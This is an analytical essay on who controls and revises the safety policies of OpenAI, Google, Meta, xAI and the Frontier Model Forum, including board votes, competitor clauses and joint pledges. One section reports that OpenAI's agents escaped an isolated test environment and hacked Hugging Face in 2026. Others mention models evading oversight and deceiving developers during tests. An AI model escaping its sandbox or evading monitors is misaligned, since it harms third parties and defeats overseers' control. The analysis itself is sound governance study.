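In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members and full legal control of the business, and investors had no vote. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors used the board's strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day.

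The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

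Employees and Microsoft had no legal right to overturn the vote. But the employees could leave, and without them OpenAI would have been worth little to anyone, including the nonprofit. Microsoft made their threat to leave credible because it had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion was in doubt.

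The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, one of the four directors stayed, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale completed the investigation.

The reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, that his conduct did not require his removal, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, responded by citing WilmerHale's findings. The two accounts are partly compatible, since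 directors may dismiss an executive because they distrust his reports about safety, without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

It is also unclear whether a better-prepared board could have dismissed the chief executive. The directors gave employees little explanation and had not secured Microsoft's support. A board that had published detailed reasons and had a respected successor ready might have kept more of the staff. The episode is strong evidence that legal control was not enough for that board that week, but weaker evidence that no board could dismiss a popular chief executive.

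Halting a release is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and few employees would resign over a month's delay, so the committee's present power may be easier to use than the power the board used in 2023. But executives must carry out the committee's decisions, and if one refused, the directors would need to credibly threaten to dismiss him. The 2025 undertakings protect the foundation's legal right to remove directors but do not prevent a mass resignation by employees.

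### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed. It must then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

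The argument for the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm when the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. Refusals still hinder a scientist with legitimate questions, while a terrorist can switch to another model. If the clause works as intended, OpenAI gives up only protection that has already lost most of its effect.

But several companies could each decide that their own contribution to the danger was too small to matter, even though together they contributed a lot. The clause also sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 7 on some scale and a careless rival's at 3, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3. A third company with a similar clause could then lower its safeguards too. OpenAI does not commit to restoring its safeguards if the rival later improves.

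The clause is stricter than Anthropic's current policy in one respect. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival's are weak, whereas at Anthropic, uncertainty about a rival's safeguards is usually a reason to go ahead.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and the public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected a decision. Ailabwatch complains that levels of assurance are unspecified, and outsiders who do not know the normal standard could hardly tell when the group had applied a lower one.

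Neither route requires an amendment. Under the ordinary process, the chief executive or a designee would make the final decision, and the board could reverse it. The clause therefore gives the executives who can rewrite the safeguards another way to reduce them, although they would have to do it publicly.

### A rewrite that had not appeared

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Four weeks later it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The breach was one reason for the rewrite, and the other was Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI had said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber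 capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability.

Halting releases could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The foundation's committee could have required closer monitoring, but only if it had known that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

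OpenAI quickly introduced monitoring that samples every token (units of text a model processes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to computing costs. From 7 August, OpenAI applied it whenever Astra used tools, and later made it compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its most capable models. OpenAI also paused some of that training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold.

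In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as People Matters reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November the company gave four outside organisations, including METR, access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking this access to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House.

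The new framework does not seem to have appeared by early December. On 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its training practices. Its *Safety* newsroom page lists nothing like it between 7 October and 9 November, although the company published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a web post from 18 November, describes OpenAI's safeguards from training to deployment. There is so far no public record of anyone approving a new text. Under the April 2025 rule, Altman or his designee would approve it after hearing from the advisory group.

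The approval process is unlikely to be the cause of the delay, since one person can approve the new text. OpenAI may be learning which of its emergency measures work, or waiting to see what governments and other developers will accept. Its lawyers may be wary of making new promises. Meanwhile, as at Anthropic, executives can relax the emergency measures without an amendment.

OpenAI also updated the framework later than it had expected. In April 2025, it had no model with Critical capability and expected to update the framework again before it had one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 framework as the standard OpenAI had applied.

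Under that framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It set out the safeguards for Astra in the September post. OpenAI therefore decided both that the duty to halt applied and what would end it, without amending the framework. It is unclear whether the August pauses were the halt that the framework required. OpenAI had not confirmed Astra's rating by then, although it had previously treated other models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

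In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for each risk area all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in different areas now hold the responsibilities, so they disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

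The 2023 framework made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the text and reporting to the board every month. The 2025 version assigned it neither task, so by 2026 executives could reorganise the team, whatever the extent of the changes, without amending the framework. If nobody now assesses all the risks together, directors may also find it harder to learn of a danger that spans two areas, such as a model using its hacking skills to escape the company's control.

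California has since tried to force changes from outside. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he described as one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes to its practices. Neither report mentions the 2025 memorandum.

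If the deception claim succeeds, breaking a published safety commitment will become more expensive for OpenAI. The company would then have a stronger reason to keep its existing promises, and perhaps to make fewer when it finishes the new framework.

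## Google, Meta and xAI: policies changed by management under controlling shareholders

The safety frameworks of Google, Meta and xAI do not clearly give directors or trustees a right to approve changes. Executives and their staff write the revisions. At each company, one or two shareholders hold enough votes to choose the directors who appoint those executives.

### Who decides, according to the frameworks

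Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, Google reviews the text at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the updated version. These could include the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or only a committee of executives. A right to review is weaker than a right to approve, and the framework does not specify what happens if a reviewing body objects.

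Google's rules for releases are equally vague. An "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the governance section thin because it does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had said it intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Google added the governance section in April 2026, but it names no board.

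The public knows more about who drafts the framework than about who approves it. Google DeepMind (2025) credited the staff who developed version 2.0, including Lewis Ho and Celine Smith. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) signed the announcement of version 3.0.

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, is responsible for updates. The Chief AI Officer must approve releases, but the framework does not explicitly require that officer to approve changes to its text. As the director's supervisor, the officer could presumably refuse a change anyway. Meta's board "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance", which gives it a reason to ask about the framework but no stated power over its wording. Meta also plans to let employees report breaches anonymously, though the reports would go to the two officials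 who run the process as well as to an internal governance team.

The xAI (2026) framework, which took effect on 30 June, does not identify who proposes or approves changes. It makes unnamed "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. The company calls itself xAI LLC, and a limited liability company need not have a board of directors. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, according to a copy of xAI's news page on Longterm Wiki. The framework does not mention SpaceX or give its directors any role.

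| | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Not specified | Director of Alignment and Risk, who is responsible for updates | Not specified |
| Who approves it | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| What directors do | Possibly review it | Oversee compliance | No role mentioned |
| How often the company reviews the text | At least yearly | At least yearly | "Periodically" |

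None of the governance sections sets a deadline for telling the public about a change. Google published version 3.1 without a press release, for the first time, and added a note to its September 2025 announcement. xAI (2025) said in its December 2025 framework that it intended to publish updates, but left that sentence out in June.

### What outside shareholders could achieve

The founders of Alphabet and Meta own most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had about 52% of Alphabet's votes in early 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's. Musk had about 79% of SpaceX's votes before it bought xAI, but SpaceX paid in shares, so his percentage may have changed.

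In early 2025, Meta had roughly 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 0.34 billion Class B shares with ten votes each, for a total of about 5.6 billion votes. Zuckerberg held nearly all the Class B shares, or about 3.4 billion votes. If every other shareholder backed a proposal on AI safety and he opposed it, it would get about 39% of the vote. By the same calculation, the most a proposal could get without the controlling shareholders' support is about 48% at Alphabet and 21% at SpaceX, using the pre-merger figure for SpaceX.

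Actual proposals on AI have done much worse than that. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI. The proposal got about 18% of the vote at Alphabet and 17% at Meta. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it and everybody else voted, about 44% of the outside votes at Meta were in favour. If a fifth of the outside votes went unused, the figure rises to about half, so Meta's outside shareholders may have split almost evenly. The same assumptions give a range of about 38% to 42% at Alphabet.

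Even a majority vote would probably not have changed a policy, because American shareholder proposals of this kind are normally requests that directors may decline. Arjuna asked only for a report, so the votes are weak evidence of how shareholders would view a binding safety rule.

Alphabet's two founders can outvote all other shareholders only if they agree. Each has around a quarter of the votes, so if one sided with the outside shareholders, the other would lose. They therefore count as one veto player while they agree. Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at xAI can each outvote the other shareholders alone. So can Founder LLC at Anthropic, though four of its seven members normally have to agree first.

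None of the three frameworks gives the controlling shareholders a role. These shareholders influence policy through the directors they elect and, at Meta and SpaceX, through management, since Zuckerberg and Musk are also the chief executives. Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board but leave its management to Sundar Pichai, so they are less directly involved in changing Google's policy.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

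Of the three companies, Google most clearly loosened its commitments outside its safety framework. In June 2018 it had published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai announced the principles about two months after the press reported that thousands of employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

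Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, announced the new principles in a blog post about Google's annual report on responsible AI. Google now promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In the 2018 list, Google used the same phrase to rule out any technology whose purpose broke those principles. It now uses the phrase to describe an aim of oversight, and no longer rules out any application in advance.

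Manyika and Hassabis cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, supports national security. This position is reasonable, since a ban on every weapon also prevents a company from helping a democracy defend itself, and nobody had defined the surveillance norms precisely. But the 2018 principles already allowed Google to work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity and training. Competition explains why Google might want to do more of that work, and perhaps some work on weapons, but not why it needed to remove every limit.

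Parul Koul, an engineer who was president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told WIRED she was deeply concerned that Google had dropped the commitment without input from its employees or the public. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly because of the change.

Only the two executives signed the announcement of the new principles. There is no public record of Alphabet's board voting on the principles or of anyone consulting Page and Brin, though the board may have discussed the principles at length.

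Google employees had no formal say in either year, so their influence depended on how much the company needed them. In 2018 they got the company to adopt a stricter policy within months, but in 2025 they could not keep it. Google probably had less to lose by giving way in 2018, when the dispute was over a single contract. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, which may have discouraged others from protesting.

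On the day it dropped the pledge, Google published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework is about severe risks from powerful models, so it hardly overlaps with the pledge. But Google describes the framework as consistent with its AI Principles, and executives have shown they can rewrite those principles too.

### Three records of revision

The table lists the dated versions of all three companies' frameworks. As with Anthropic, most revisions changed several things, and the last column is partly a matter of judgement.

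| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version | – |
| Google 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | A new approach to models that hide their aims; no separate category for autonomy | Unclear |
| Google 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | More risk areas, including harmful manipulation | Tightening |
| Google 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | Earlier thresholds for some risks; stronger security against insiders and well-resourced private groups | Mostly tightening |
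| Meta 1.0 and 1.1 | From Feb 2025 | First versions | – |
| Meta 2 | 8 Apr 2026 | Loss of control added; new public reports; a softer rule for the most dangerous models | Mixed, mostly tightening |
| xAI drafts | 10 and 20 Feb 2025 | Future models only | – |
| xAI, first final version | 20 Aug 2025 | Existing models covered; different test thresholds from the drafts | Mixed |
| xAI, second version | 30 Dec 2025 | A broader definition of catastrophe; periodic audits | Tightening |
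| xAI, third version | 30 Jun 2026 | No numerical thresholds; manipulation added; a full assessment every year | Mixed |

Google's latest revision added two Tracked Capability Levels, which apply when a model could cause significant harm that falls short of severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control. The GovAI analysis describes both as welcome additions but the second as vague. It also notes that, for the weapons level, Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. In October, Google assessed its latest model against the new levels in a safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

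Google can relax its safeguards without revising its framework. When it decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider that other companies' models are just as capable and have fewer protections, since its own release would then add little risk. It may also accept a lower level of security than the framework recommends if that level matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI's competitor clause, Google's rules don't require a public acknowledgement. When a model reaches an early-warning threshold, staff may also move the threshold if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from dangerous.

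Meta announced the second version of its policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which calls it "more rigorous" than the original. It is more rigorous in several respects. Meta added loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk, after cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It now promises a public report for each frontier release and regular assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It also widened its critical category to cover models whose further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, even if they would not uniquely enable one.

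Meta softened its rule for critical models. Its earlier framework required it to stop development, while the new one, under the heading "Develop with Mitigations", lets it continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere, the new framework more firmly requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower first. Meta would therefore still have to stop until it had such safeguards, but the default is now to look for a way to continue. Meta published the framework on the same day as its safety report on a new model, Muse Spark, so outsiders had no time to comment on the rules first.

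### xAI's missed deadline and missing numbers

xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025 and promised an updated version "within three months" (xAI, 2025). It repeated the promise in another draft on 20 February. It published the final text on 20 August, three months after the later deadline (xAI, 2025).

The delay mattered because the drafts covered only models "not currently in development". xAI says Grok 4 began training around September 2024, so the drafts did not apply to it when xAI released it in July 2025. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another ailabwatch post, Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at release and xAI had only a few safety staff. The small staff is a more likely explanation for the missed deadline than any approval rule.

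xAI's August text allowed a model to be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. Ailabwatch considered the limit on lying nearly worthless. Half is very lenient, evasive answers do not count as lies, and a model that was deceiving its developers could behave well during the test. The limit on restricted questions was more useful, although xAI did not specify whether it covered attempts to trick the model.

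In December xAI kept both numbers and broadened its definition of catastrophe. The August text focused on events that killed more than 100 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. The December text used the definition in California law, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

In June 2026 xAI removed both numbers and the list of named tests. It now releases a model if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", without publishing the levels it uses. It no longer requires risk owners to carry out periodic audits, and relies on legal and compliance reviews instead. Other parts of the policy became stricter. xAI added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, and it stopped relying on models being worse at hacking than human professionals, conceding that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help. The June text probably covers the risks better, but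 outsiders have lost a figure they could hold the company to. For example, they can't tell whether xAI would now release a model that answered 6% of restricted questions, which would have broken the December rule.

xAI has also changed a safety document without announcing it. Ailabwatch found that a day or two after publishing Grok 4's model card, which describes the model and its tests, xAI removed the references to testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The card still gave 20 August as the date of its last update.

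### Did fewer veto players mean faster change?

Fewer vetoes make more changes possible, but somebody still has to want a change and write it. Google's three revisions came 233 days apart on average, and Meta took 14 months to produce its second version. Between late February and early July 2026, Google, Meta and xAI each published one version, while Anthropic, whose board must approve every new text, published five. The three companies' changes were not obviously larger than Anthropic's either. Google dropped its weapons pledge without any recorded vote, but Anthropic also dropped a pledge, its commitment to pause, after a recorded vote.

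One reason may be that these frameworks contain fewer fixed duties. Anthropic had to correct its text partly because it had missed a deadline and outgrown the tests it named. Google's staff can choose new tests, move an alert threshold or accept a different safeguard without changing the text. A company that leaves most decisions to judgement rarely needs to amend its framework, so infrequent revisions at Google are poor evidence of inertia.

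Outsiders also cannot easily tell how many veto players there are. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose who holds the votes, but not which committee approved a safety policy. Outsiders can therefore be sure that nobody at Meta can outvote Zuckerberg, but not that Google's unnamed governance bodies are weak. One of those bodies may have sent back a draft of version 3.1, or all of them may have approved it without reading it. The lack of obstacles is better established at xAI, because Musk's voting control would let him overrule any internal body the framework omits.

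### The case for one accountable person

Concentrated control helps when rules need tightening quickly. Suppose tests showed that a new Meta model could evade its monitors. Zuckerberg could order a stricter rule the same day, whereas directors at Anthropic who wanted one against the founders' wishes would need four votes and then a draft from reluctant staff. Investors who disliked an expensive delay could not remove Zuckerberg. If he did nothing, employees, reporters and regulators would know whom to blame, which is harder to determine when seven directors share a decision.

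A change in Grok's behavior is a small example of that speed. Grok still gave detailed instructions for making a nerve agent when ailabwatch tested it after the August 2025 framework came out, but about a week later it refused. The change didn't require a policy amendment or a vote, although a company with several veto players could presumably have made it just as fast.

The same control lets a controlling shareholder loosen a commitment just as quickly, even one in the company's charter. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider the public good. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, but the public didn't learn of this until CNBC reported it in August 2025. People who rely on a commitment need it to hold even if the person who made it changes their mind, and blaming that person afterwards is a weak substitute if nobody can remove them.

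Tightening safety commitments quickly also depends on the owner's attention. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years and could have imposed almost any rule on xAI, yet ailabwatch judged the company's first finalized safety framework "profoundly unserious". No one else at the company had a published right to insist on a better one.

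## The Frontier Model Forum and joint pledges: who can change a promise made together

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also made safety promises jointly with other firms. A joint promise could be harder to weaken than one company's policy, because a firm that wanted to relax it might first have to persuade its rivals. But that is true only if the firms must decide together and the decision binds each of them.

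### Six firms and their delegates

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to establish or join a body that would develop shared safety standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but xAI is not a member.

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit funded by its members' fees. Its *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Forum under a board of company representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names one representative for each firm.

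| Firm | Delegate | Job at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

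Most of these delegates work on policy, and none is a chief executive. They can agree on a guideline at the Forum but cannot write it into their companies' frameworks. If Sellitto backed a stricter testing standard, Anthropic would still have to amend its policy in the usual way.

The best evidence on voting comes from the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq has republished. The Forum reported that it had one class of voting members and that each member could appoint one director. It also reported that no governance decisions were reserved for the members themselves, so a firm has to act through the director it appoints.

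The return reports five voting directors but lists only four serving company delegates, so Meserole was probably the fifth. If he still has a vote, the board now has seven votes and he could break a tie between the firms. The Forum's governance pages give no voting threshold. The Forum is a Delaware corporation, so a majority of the directors present can decide ordinary business unless its own documents require more.

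The founders originally planned to get advice from outside the industry. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, they promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives.

The Forum comes closest to controlling its members' policies when it admits them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a firm to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, commit to funding the Forum for at least three years, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. A company that scrapped its framework would no longer meet these criteria, but one that loosened it probably would. Anthropic still met them after it dropped its pause pledge, because it can still delay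 a model.

It is unclear who votes on admission. The tax return mentions an "exclusive right to appoint members", which could cover admitting new firms or only appointing directors. The Forum has not published a procedure for expelling a member, and expulsion would be expensive because the Forum would lose that firm's dues. Membership dues brought in $2 million in the year to June 2024, for most of which the Forum had four members, and operating revenue for the 2025 financial year was $3 million. Both figures are consistent with each firm paying an equal fee of $500,000.

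### Guidance and an agreement to share information

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports as of September 2026. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. The briefs describe practices that members may adopt, and none of the Forum's published mandates lets it amend a member's framework or order a member to follow its advice.

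Guidance can still influence what companies write. The Forum claims a key role in developing safety frameworks, and its May 2025 brief on biology described an emerging consensus on when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. A safety officer can cite such a brief when asking a sceptical board for a stricter threshold, but an executive can also cite it to argue for loosening a company rule that goes further than the consensus.

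The member firms went beyond guidance in March 2025, when they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This could make some safety commitments easier to apply. Anthropic, for example, needs to know how close its rivals are before it can tell whether its policy obliges it to delay. But the three categories do not include whether a member has kept its own safeguards in place, so a firm could comply with the agreement without telling the others that it had relaxed a test.

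### Pledges without a governing body

The industry's other joint promises have signatories but no board. Four of them matter here.

| Pledge | Who signed | Changing or leaving it | Who might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Meant to last until regulation covers the same issues | Outside researchers |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Each company may change its approach if it explains why in public | Anyone who compares the companies' frameworks |
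| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Six named executives and President Trump | No known procedure | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Leaders of nine companies and nine governments | No procedure | National authorities and outside evaluators |

The first two texts list the companies but not the people who committed them. According to Longterm Wiki, companies at Seoul promised to publish their own safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The signatories agreed that each company would choose its own thresholds for intolerable risk, so the joint pledge largely committed each company to write its own promises.

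Individual executives signed the Accord for their companies. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for it rather than its chief executive, Sam Altman. The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

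Executives cannot provide the fourth layer alone, because only a board can create a board committee. At Meta this is a formality, because Zuckerberg has voting control. xAI may not have a board, so its parent, SpaceX, would probably have to create the committee.

The Accord also leaves the companies to work out the details together. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that nobody has defined who would judge whether a company's controls are "robust", or what sanctions would follow if they were not. It also mentions the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that break their public promises. A regulator could then enforce a voluntary pledge, but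 only after a company had broken it. A company that announced its withdrawal beforehand would be harder to accuse of deception.

Another objection in the same analysis is that smaller and future developers had no say in the Accord and have no obligations under it. Some large companies also did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

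Microsoft did sign the Paris Declaration six weeks later, but Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Declaration. The developers that signed the Declaration promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also accepted oversight by national authorities, which goes further than the Accord. But the American government, which has the most direct authority over Anthropic and OpenAI, did not sign.

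### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for conduct that companies publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

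The scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how, so a company that scores zero may still have kept its promise. But outsiders can rely only on what companies disclose, which is a serious weakness in a pledge that depends on outsiders to notice a breach. Nobody was responsible for checking under the 2023 text, and the administration that collected the commitments left office in January 2025.

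### Six firms, one of which prefers the old text

Suppose six firms have promised to wait at least 60 days between finishing a frontier model and releasing it. Five of them now want to wait only 30 days. The sixth, Firm F, wants to keep the 60-day promise and will follow it whatever the others do. Assume that the firms obey any rule they can change by a vote, and that only embarrassment deters them from breaking a pledge they signed separately.

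| Arrangement | Joint text afterwards | What the five do | What Firm F does | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change needs all six votes | 60 days | Wait 60 days | Waits 60 days | 60 days |
| Change needs two-thirds, or four votes | 30 days | Wait 30 days | Waits 60 days | 35 days |
| Separate signatures | 60 days | Wait 30 days | Waits 60 days | 35 days |

Unanimity gives Firm F a veto. Under the two-thirds rule, it loses the vote and would need two allies to block the change. With separate signatures, nobody has the power to amend the text, so there is no vote. The text stays at 60 days while five of the six firms halve their wait.

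The two-thirds vote and the separate signatures lead to the same conduct, but the vote leaves an accurate record of it. A joint text can look very stable simply because nobody needs to change it, so someone who read only the separately signed pledge would believe that the industry still waited 60 days.

Now suppose the five want to tighten the rule to 90 days and Firm F still prefers 60. If the five will wait longer whatever Firm F does, they can do so under any of the arrangements, since the rule sets only a minimum. But if they fear losing customers and will wait 90 days only if Firm F does too, Firm F can keep everyone at 60 days, either by using its veto or, under separate signatures, by staying at 60 itself. Only the two-thirds rule gets all six to 90 days, and only if Firm F cannot leave when it loses the vote.

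A right of exit also weakens unanimity, because five firms that could not persuade Firm F to loosen the rule could leave together and sign a new pledge without that firm.

Delegates add delay even when everybody agrees. If the six firms need 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 weeks to approve a new text internally, a unanimous change takes 12 weeks because it has to wait for the slowest firm. A two-thirds vote can pass after six weeks, when the fourth firm is ready. If the firms signed separately, the fastest firm can change its conduct after two weeks without telling the others.

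The 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a similar pledge from its own policy, and in April Meta softened its rule for the most dangerous models. The Seoul text stayed the same. It is loose enough that whether either company broke its promise is debatable. Each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it gives its reasons publicly, which Anthropic did at length.

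### The limits that competition law sets

A rule that firms can enforce on one another would be stronger, but some such rules are risky under competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. A firm that acts alone makes no agreement, so Anthropic was free to delay training its next model in November. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had agreed to delay together, customers could have accused them of restricting supply.

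Good intentions are not enough to defend an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Developers who agreed to slow down because a race between them was dangerous would make a similar argument.

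Many joint safety measures are much easier to defend. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its effect on competition, and a shared test for dangerous capabilities doesn't have to reduce any company's output. The Forum's agreement covers jailbreaks and threats, which companies can discuss without revealing prices or release dates. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers.

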